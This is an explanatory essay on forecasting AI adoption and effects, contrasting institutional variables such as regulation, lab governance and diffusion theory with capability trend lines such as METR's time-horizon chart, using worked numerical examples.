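# Forecasting AI Outcomes from Institutions Rather Than Capability Trends

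## What does it mean to forecast AI from institutions instead of trend lines?

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a capability trend line into the future. The line plots a measure of what AI models can do, such as their exam scores, over time. Another approach starts from institutions, the lasting rules that shape what people and organisations do and the arrangements for enforcing them. An institutional forecaster asks how many people a regulator employs, who can dismiss the head of an AI company, or how easily a researcher can get a work visa. The two approaches often lead to different forecasts of the same event, and which is more accurate is an open empirical question.

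Suppose someone asks whether, by the end of 2029, at least half of the public hospitals in each of two countries, A and B, will use the same AI model to read chest X-rays. A trend forecaster collects the scores of successive models on X-rays that radiologists have already diagnosed, fits a curve, and finds that it passes the average radiologist's score in, say, 2027. The forecaster allows a couple of years for hospitals to buy and install the model, expects it to be on sale in both countries, and answers "probably yes".

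An institutional forecaster asks how long each country's medical-device regulator takes to approve a product, who pays when the model misses a tumour, and whether patients' scans may leave the country for a server abroad. She spends little time on capability trends. If the public insurer in country B pays only for scans that a doctor has read, hospitals there save nothing by using the model. She concludes that hospitals will probably use it in A but probably not in B, so her forecast for both countries together is no.

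The trend forecaster ignored the differences between the two countries, and the institutional forecaster didn't consider how good the model would be. The model's quality matters because a good enough model might lead the insurer in B to change its rule.

### What counts as an institution

The economic historian Douglass North (1994) gave the usual definition of institutions in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Economic Performance Through Time*: "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These include formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and codes of conduct, and the enforcement of both. In the hospital case, the device law is a formal constraint. A refusal by radiologists to sign reports on scans they have not looked at would be an informal one, and it may matter more. Enforcement belongs in the definition because people behave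 differently under a law with two hundred inspectors than under the same law with two.

North distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations, which are the players, such as firms, regulators and universities. By this definition, regulators and labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) are organisations, while the charter that binds a lab's directors is an institution. Forecasters can still use the size of a regulator's staff as evidence about institutions, because it measures enforcement.

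North also held that people with bargaining power create formal rules to serve their own interests, and that these rules need not be efficient for society. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that B's payment rule will change just because patients would benefit. In *Institutions*, North (1991) wrote that institutions "evolve incrementally". Next year's rules therefore mostly resemble this year's, which is why forecasters can use them as predictors. North thought technology mattered too. In the same article, he wrote that institutions and technology together determine the cost of making and enforcing a deal.

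Institutional variables, the measurable features of institutions that a forecaster can use as predictors, fall for AI into four families.

- Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to write, staff, enforce and revise rules, as distinct from its having passed them. One could measure it by the median number of days a device regulator takes to decide on an AI product.
- Lab governance structure covers who owns a lab, who can appoint or remove its leaders, and which duties bind them. The share of board seats that outside investors can fill is a simple measure.
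- Talent mobility is how freely AI researchers and engineers move between employers and countries. A forecaster might count the share of a country's new AI doctorates who work abroad five years later.
- State-industry ties are the contracts, funding, ownership, personnel and controls that link a government to AI companies. Government contracts as a share of a lab's revenue would capture part of this.

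Some of the families fit North's definition better than others. Device law and board rules are constraints in his sense. Talent mobility is a flow of people, and it depends on pay and where the best models are as well as on visa rules and employment contracts. Government contracts may also grow because models have become more useful. So if mobility or government contracts seem to predict an AI outcome, a forecaster has to check whether capability was driving both the predictor and the outcome.

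### Capability, adoption and safety practice

People forecasting AI may have different outcomes in mind. Capability is what a model can do, such as match a radiologist on a test set of X-rays. Adoption is people or organisations actually using the model, not just having access to it. Safety practice is what a lab does, rather than what it promises, to find and reduce the dangers of its models. For the X-ray model, this includes whether its maker tested it on blurred images from old machines before selling it, and what the company did when the model failed.

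In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They find that most forecasting methods focus mainly on capability. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

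Forecasts of AI capability and of full automation can differ widely even within a single survey. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, the even-odds date was 2116. Some of the 69-year difference may come from wording alone, since the review also lists sensitivity to framing as a weakness of such surveys. But a forecaster who uses one date to answer the other question will be off by decades, by the respondents' own estimates.

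Safety practice needs its own heading because it does not follow from the other two. Two labs can sell equally capable models to equal numbers of customers but test them with very different levels of care. A capability curve may indicate when a danger becomes possible, but not whether anyone at a particular company has the authority to delay a release.

### Variation between places and over time

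The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing how countries or companies differ at one time from how each one changes over time.

Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the United States (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). For the second quarter, a summary by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) gives 73.3 percent for the Emirates, and a Chinese summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 33.0 percent for the United States. People in both countries can use much the same models, and American labs build many of the best, so capability alone cannot account for a gap of about 40 percentage points. Microsoft drew a similar conclusion about the end of 2025 in *Global AI adoption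 in 2025*, writing that American leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad use.

Institutions alone, however, cannot account for the rise in the world figure over time. It rose from 16.3 percent to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and to 18.8 percent in the second, but constitutions, liability law and professional habits did not change much across the world in those six months. Better models may have caused the rise, but so may lower prices or the spread of a habit from one user to the next, which is the subject of diffusion theory.

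The word "alone" matters in both halves of the argument. A fixed difference between countries can still determine how strongly each responds to a shared change. Between the first and second quarters, as new models reached all three countries, use rose by 3.2 points in the Emirates, 1.7 in the United States and, according to อินโฟเควสท์, 3.5 in South Korea. The models also differ slightly between countries. Some of that difference is institutional, because some labs do not sell in some countries, but some is a difference in capability, because a model that handles English better than Khmer is less capable in Cambodia.

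Institutions also don't account for every difference that capability leaves unexplained. Researchers often use a measure called exposure, the share of work that current AI could speed up or perform, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Exposure varies between countries because their mixes of jobs differ. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tested exposure against three sets of national adoption data, and by itself it strongly predicted adoption in all three. Once the statistical model also included national income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure added essentially nothing. Neither income nor the mix of jobs is an institution, although institutions may have helped to produce both.

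Within Europe the pattern looks somewhat different. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers generative AI at work in 35 countries, measures how steeply use rises with exposure in each country. That slope correlated at 0.88 with the share of workers who use a computer almost all the time, and the differences did not seem to divide richer countries from poorer ones. Among countries with many computer users, job training and mentally demanding work went with steeper slopes. Training provision is fairly close to an institutional variable, but time spent at a computer is not, so anyone who wants to show that institutions predict adoption has to control for factors like computer use.

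### One formula for both kinds of forecast

Capability and institutions can enter the same forecast:

P(outcome) = Σ_c P(outcome | c, institutions) × P(c)

Here c is a capability level that models might reach by the forecast date, and P(c) is the probability that they reach that level and no higher. The other term is a conditional forecast, the probability of the outcome given c and the institutions described. The forecaster multiplies the two terms for each level and adds the results.

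The table applies this to the hospitals, using only invented numbers. For simplicity, it assumes that there is one leading model, which both countries could buy, and that once capability is known, a decision in A is independent of a decision in B.

| Best X-ray model by 2029 | P(c) | Half of A's hospitals use it | Half of B's hospitals use it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than an average radiologist | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
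| About equal | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Better than nearly all | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.157 |

For country A the sum is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.56. The P(c) column is the same for both countries, so the whole gap between 56 and 23 percent comes from the conditional forecasts. The answer to the original question is about 16 percent. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.23 gives 13 percent, which is too low because a very good model would raise use in both countries at once.

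If faster progress changes the P(c) column to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the chance that both countries reach the mark rises to 23 percent. If instead progress stays as it was and B adopts A's institutions, the chance rises to 37 percent. With other invented numbers, faster progress could have the larger effect. The exercise lets two people who disagree about the hospitals check whether they disagree about the model or about the insurer.

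Published forecasts often fix one term of the formula and analyze the other. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) reconstructs the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of what AI will add to economic output over ten years. Language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would pay for itself in about 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of tasks. Costs on these fall by about 15 percent. The total gain comes to roughly 0.8 percent, close to the 0.7 percent that Acemoglu published. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a slightly better version of existing language models, but objects that ten years will bring models able to do tasks that present ones cannot do at all. In the formula, Acemoglu put all the probability on one value of c. Erdil trusts extrapolation for tasks that models already do at some minimal level, but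 for the rest he prefers to reason from the computing power and data that a human brain needs.

Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026 expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than present systems, but they expected American output and labour force participation to stay near their historical trends. Their caution is mostly in the conditional term, which covers everything that stands between a capable model and its effects, including costs and skills. A low value is therefore not yet evidence that institutions are the cause.

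This simple formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that institutions are known and stay fixed until the date in question, though an impressive model may lead to a new law. A fuller version would also sum over the possible institutions, weighting each by its probability given c. The second assumption is that the institutions under study don't affect the chance of reaching each capability level. That is reasonable for a small country that buys its models from abroad, but much less so for a government that controls the supply of advanced chips or a lab whose owners decide how much to spend on the next model.

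### What "predicts better" requires

A comparison of the two methods is fair only if both forecasters answer the same question with information from the same date. "Models will match radiologists in 2027" and "hospitals in B will not use them before 2032" answer different questions, and both could be true. Hindsight is a particular danger for institutional accounts written afterwards, because a researcher who already knows which countries adopted a technology can usually find some rule that those countries share. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which checks the method on cases that nobody used to build it.

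The next step is to score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each possible result and what happened (1 if that result occurred, 0 if it didn't), summed over the possible results and averaged over all the forecasts. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for someone who is always certain and always wrong. Many later users count only the "yes" side of a yes-or-no question, which halves the score.

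A forecasting score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30 percent every time, which would have scored 0.42. That forecaster wouldn't have known the 30 percent in advance, and a guess of 20 percent based on past climate would have scored 0.44, also much worse than the real forecasts.

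The simplest forecast of AI adoption is that the next figure will match the last, and it is hard to beat. The United States ranked 21st in Microsoft's table in both of the first two quarters of 2026, and the Emirates and Singapore led the table in the second quarter, as they had at the end of 2025. Copying the old ranking would have predicted the new one well. So would almost any slow-changing institutional variable that happened to match the old ranking, which is why countries that change rank are a better test. IT之家 singles out Saudi Arabia, which climbed from 30th to 25th in one quarter. For worldwide adoption, extending the first quarter's rise in a straight line gave a forecast of 19.3 percent for the second quarter. The actual figure was 18.8 percent, and a forecast of no change would have missed by twice as much. The straight-line forecast uses past adoption and no measure of capability,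 so forecasts from institutions and forecasts from capability trends both have to beat it.

The choice of questions can determine which method forecasts better. If all the questions compare fifty countries on one date, a capability trend line must lose because it gives every country the same answer. If they all concern the world total from quarter to quarter, fixed institutions can't help predict the changes. Fifty countries in one year also provide fewer than fifty independent tests, since they all share a single outcome for capability. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast changes under a different policy, which would separate the two terms of the formula more cleanly. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, and they note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from.

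## Why might institutions decide what happens to a technology?

A forecaster relying on country B's payment rule needs a reason to think it causes the low use of X-ray models. If the two are only correlated, the rule will stop predicting use as soon as something else changes. Economists and historians have described several ways institutions can affect how much a technology is used, mostly from cases much older than AI.

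### Rules change the cost of using a technology

In North's account, institutions affect what happens to a technology through transaction costs, which are the costs of finding out what one is buying, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. A hospital that buys an X-ray model pays for the licence, for lawyers to settle who is liable for a missed tumour, and for staff to check the model on the hospital's own patients. If the total is more than the model saves, the hospital does without the model, however accurate it is.

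North took his examples from early European trade. Laws against usury did not stop merchants from lending at interest. Lenders disguised the interest as a penalty for late payment or hid it in an exchange rate, which made contracts more expensive to write and harder to enforce. So a ban can reduce an activity even when people evade it. Marine insurance, by contrast, encouraged trade. By the sixteenth century a merchant could insure a voyage on a printed form with blanks for the ship's name and the premium, and could treat shipwreck as a known cost. If an insurer were willing to cover a hospital for an AI model's mistakes, the hospital could treat those mistakes in much the same way.

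North also thought that trade shaped institutions. As trade grew, merchants had more to gain from better ways of enforcing contracts, and better enforcement then increased trade. A profitable enough AI product might likewise lead its sellers and buyers to create the institutions it needs.

### People who would lose can block it

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that organised groups defending their own income, which he called distributional coalitions, can slow or stop technical progress. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, worked out when such groups succeed. They seldom win in the market, so they turn to licensing, safety rules and tariffs, or to strikes and arson. After a Nuremberg coppersmith improved the lathe in 1561, a guild of metal turners persuaded the city council to make him promise not to sell it outside his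 craft.

In Mokyr's account, resistance to a technology is more likely to succeed when the threatened skill is valuable and specialised, and when the losers are few and organised while the gains are spread over many consumers. The outcome also depends on whose side the government takes. Radiologists would have a better chance of resisting than freelance translators because they have long training and professional bodies.

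The theory is easier to apply once the outcome is known. British handloom weavers had as much to lose as anyone, but their riots in the 1820s did not slow the power loom, while riots by farm labourers at about the same time did slow threshing machines. Mokyr attributes the weavers' failure to the losers being more dispersed than the winners, but farm labourers were hardly concentrated either. He also concedes that the effects of resistance are hard to measure.

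A forecaster can't tell a rule's purpose from its text. American meatpackers pushed for the inspection laws of 1890 and 1891 partly to protect themselves from competition that refrigerated railway cars made possible. But some resistance to new technology also keeps out bad inventions, and Mokyr lists asbestos and leaded petrol among the technologies that probably did more harm than good.

### Early choices become costly to reverse

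More than half of the world's railways use a track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have usually preferred something wider. The railway builder George Stephenson copied it from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that a railway gains by matching its neighbours' gauge, and that it can't replace its track without replacing its wheels. The economic historian Paul David generalised from such cases. He expected a choice to persist when the parts of a system have to fit together, when each user gains from others making the same choice, and when the investment is hard to undo.

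*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this idea. Suppose two techniques compete. Each adopter gets 10 units of benefit from the one they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 1 unit for every ten people who have already adopted the technique they choose. At first, everyone picks the one they prefer. But if one technique happens to get more than twenty adopters ahead, the added benefit from its extra users exceeds the 2-unit difference in preference, and everyone afterwards chooses it.

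In another version of the model, the worse technique wins. One technique gives its first adopter a return of 10, rising to 19 after ninety adoptions, while its rival's return starts at 4 and rises to 31 over the same number. Each newcomer compares the established technique's return with the 4 offered by the unused rival, so nobody adopts the rival. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the rival's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that early on neither buyers nor sellers may know which technique will turn out better. Liebowitz and Margolis did weaken the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, by citing studies that found an advantage of at most 6 percent for the rival Dvorak layout.

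Path dependence helps forecasters only once a choice has settled. By 1900, someone could safely have predicted that British trains would keep their gauge, though no one could have deduced in 1800 which gauge would win. Arthur drew this conclusion himself in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, where he wrote that increasing returns raise serious questions about whether accurate economic prediction is possible.

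North applied the same reasoning to institutions. Organisations grow up around the existing rules and then have an interest in keeping them. Newly independent Latin American states adopted constitutions inspired by the US constitution, but one after another returned to centralised bureaucratic control. A country that copies another's AI law may likewise not get the same results.

### Firms must reorganise before they gain

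In a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", David asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity and compared them with electric motors. About twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, 3 percent of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

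*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories adopted electric motors. Owners at first used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines through belts. Often they just added the motor to their existing equipment. The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without shutting down the rest.

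Electric motors supplied just over 50 percent of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same ten years, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year.

Much of the delay in electrifying factories was unrelated to institutions, since old steam- and water-powered plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. But David and Wright also say institutions helped end the delay, so better motors alone do not explain the timing. Utilities escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them build regional networks and sell cheaper power. War and then immigration laws cut off the supply of European workers, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. That pushed factories towards a more stable and better-qualified workforce,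 which suited the new plants.

### The diffusion curve

Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The usual formula for this pattern is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of people or organisations using the technology at time t. K is the ceiling that use approaches, r sets the speed, and t0 is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The curve follows from assuming that use grows at the rate rA(1 − A/K). Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and it slows again near the ceiling because few potential users remain. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

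Institutions can change both K and r. A rule that only a doctor may sign a report lowers the ceiling, K, and a two-year approval process or a slow reorganisation lowers the speed, r. Capability also affects both, because a better model is worth using for more tasks and buyers adopt it sooner. It affects t0 too, because it determines when the technology first becomes useful. Every country that can buy the model shares its release date, but t0 differs between countries because it also depends on K and r.

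Two hypothetical countries, X and Y, get the same models on the same day, and both start with 2 percent of firms using them. All the values are invented. Adoption in X has a ceiling of 80 percent and a speed of 0.8 per year, while adoption in Y has a ceiling of 40 percent and a speed of 0.4 per year. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if Y matched X only in its ceiling or only in its speed.

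| Country | K | r | Use in year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 0.8 | 9.0% | 46.7% | 79.0% |
| Y | 40% | 0.4 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 29.7% |
| Y with X's speed | 40% | 0.8 | 8.3% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| Y with X's ceiling | 80% | 0.4 | 4.3% | 12.7% | 46.7% |

With identical models, use in year 5 is more than four times as high in X as in Y. Most of that gap comes from speed, but by year 10 the ceiling matters more. Doubling Y's ceiling raises use in year 2 only from 4.2 to 4.3 percent. Early adoption figures are therefore very weak evidence of the ceiling, and anyone forecasting it at that stage needs other evidence, such as which uses the law allows.

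The formula treats K as fixed, but with AI it may change. If a better model doubled Y's ceiling in year 5, use in year 10 would be about 44 percent instead of 30. Whether a better model would do that depends on why the ceiling was low. It would raise the ceiling if hospitals in Y avoid the current model because it misses tumours, but if they avoid it because of a payment rule like B's, the ceiling will stay the same until the insurer changes the rule.

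### The argument that AI will spread like earlier technologies

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but they expect its effects to take decades. They separate the invention of new methods, product development, adoption and diffusion, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. People have to change their habits, and firms and laws may have to change too. They argue that economic effects would therefore be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

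The evidence that institutions decide what happens to a technology is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to be slow to accept new tools.

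Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. They found that most relied on decades-old techniques, and they name safety as a major reason. But an agency might also keep a simple formula because a complex one predicts no better, which would be a limit of capability.

For work that isn't dangerous, they stress how little people use the AI tools available to them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They mention copywriters and translators as exceptions, because both had already lost substantial work. Many of them are freelancers without a licence to protect them, so Mokyr's theory would have predicted little successful resistance.

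The two men have since clarified and narrowed the argument. In September 2025, in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that users change their behaviour slowly but predictably, whereas institutional reform is much more uncertain. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear. This is a problem for forecasting from institutions, which may determine the outcome and still be hard to predict.

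In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument from slow diffusion to jobs and the economy but not to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. The danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Institutions still matter for defence, since schools, hospitals and small government agencies need money and coordination to protect themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the American federal government is good at providing either.

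### Objections and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can have access to AI without adopting it. AI reaches users over the existing internet, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months. But they argue that those first users were curious people trying a free product, and a year later the total was apparently only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day.

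That last example also supports the opposing view. The use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with an automatic switch between models. A single product update had removed the need to choose a model from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Researchers can find out how much faster by measuring hours of use and the tasks involved instead of counting accounts.

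A more serious objection is that AI can do the work of adopting AI. During electrification, engineers had to learn on the job how to redesign factories. A capable AI agent could study a firm's records, connect its software, rewrite its procedures and train its staff, and thousands of copies could do this at once. Capability would then directly raise r in the logistic curve, and experience with electric motors would be a poor guide to how fast firms adopt AI.

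Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules limit what firms can share, and AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay. They also note that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This shows that adoption still took human labour in 2025, but not that it always will.

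The disagreement is about how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting for permission. An AI agent can do the work, but it can't grant a licence or change an insurer's payment rule. Researchers could measure the two parts by following individual projects from purchase to daily use and recording what delayed each one. They should include new firms, because a company that starts out with AI has nothing to reorganise. The same was true of new plants in the 1920s. Existing firms can take longer to reorganise where professional licensing keeps new ones out.

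A lab can use a model internally as soon as it has trained it, without waiting for outside institutions to sign a contract or approve its use, and its staff know better than anyone how to work with it. If the model speeds up AI research, the lab can build the next one sooner. Capability could then advance quickly while hospitals and courts were still deciding what to do about much older models. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, treats this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, as a central point of disagreement.

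Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Their reply is convincing for hospital use in country B, but much weaker for what happens inside a lab, such as how fast its models improve or how carefully it tests them. The institutions that matter there are the lab's own, including its rules on who can order a pause. How much models speed up a lab's research is an empirical question, but outsiders need the lab's records to answer it.

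Some of the dispute is not empirical. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with past technologies. Early adoption data cannot settle which past technologies, if any, are the right comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as a worldview, and as advice as well as prediction. They have not attached probabilities to it and decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail, so nobody can give the position as a whole a Brier score.

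They propose one test. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform a given field. If the field still changes slowly after that, the obstacles lie outside the technology. If it changes within a year or two, they were wrong about that field.

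## How accurate have capability trend lines been?

Capability trend lines give specific values for specific dates, so anyone can check them against what happened. Since 2022, researchers have asked several groups to forecast AI test scores, revenue and public opinion, and have graded some of the forecasts for accuracy. Most forecasts of test scores were either close or too low. Forecasts of revenue were also too low, some by about half.

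### From test results to a trend line

The best-known capability trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times.

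Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h were 2 hours and a were 0.7, both invented values, the model would have a 67 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which would be about half an hour in this example.

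The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it had an even chance of success on average, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To make a forecast, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth:

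H(T) = H₀ × 2^((T − T₀)/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date T₀, and d is the doubling time. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did.

The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the most recent figure as about four months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

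A forecaster therefore has to decide which years of data to fit the trend to. In January 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. A four-month doubling time would have implied 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

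Greenblatt had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. He found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling and thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon less than a third as long.

### The choice of vertical axis

The increase from five hours to twelve was larger, in hours, than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, or five months of progress at the recent rate. The same two measurements can suggest a sudden jump or steady growth, depending on the scale.

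The percentage of METR's tasks that models complete also appears to rise fairly steadily. Harder tasks tend to take people several times longer, so converting this percentage into human hours turns a steady rise into exponential growth. Whether AI is improving exponentially depends on whether hours or percentages better measure ability, and the data cannot settle that.

Equal distances on the logarithmic scale aren't equally hard to cover either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone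 who fitted a trend line while models were improving within the 2-to-30-minute range would have had reason to expect slower growth afterwards.

Errors in the horizons matter less for forecasting. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 changes when the line reaches a given length by about five months. He could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

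METR has also begun to run out of tasks that are long enough. It warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

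AI time horizons may be much shorter on ordinary work than on tasks a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the tasks differ in kind, METR's trend line could be accurate for its own tests and still be a poor guide to what an employer can delegate.

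### Faster progress at Anthropic

A trend line also fails if the rate of progress changes. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the lab's research. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

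The estimate rests largely on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score, much as an IQ score does. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

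"Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and the size of a point depends on the assumed curve relating a model's ability to its test scores. Forecasts also depend on the choice of trend line, because curves that fit past scores about equally well can give very different forecasts. Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, has fitted capability data with a straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic and an exponential, among others.

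The blogger dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the data fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at the public models might see a jump with no lasting change in the growth rate, but that the results from unreleased models rule this out. A forecaster without access to a lab's internal results would have recognised the change later.

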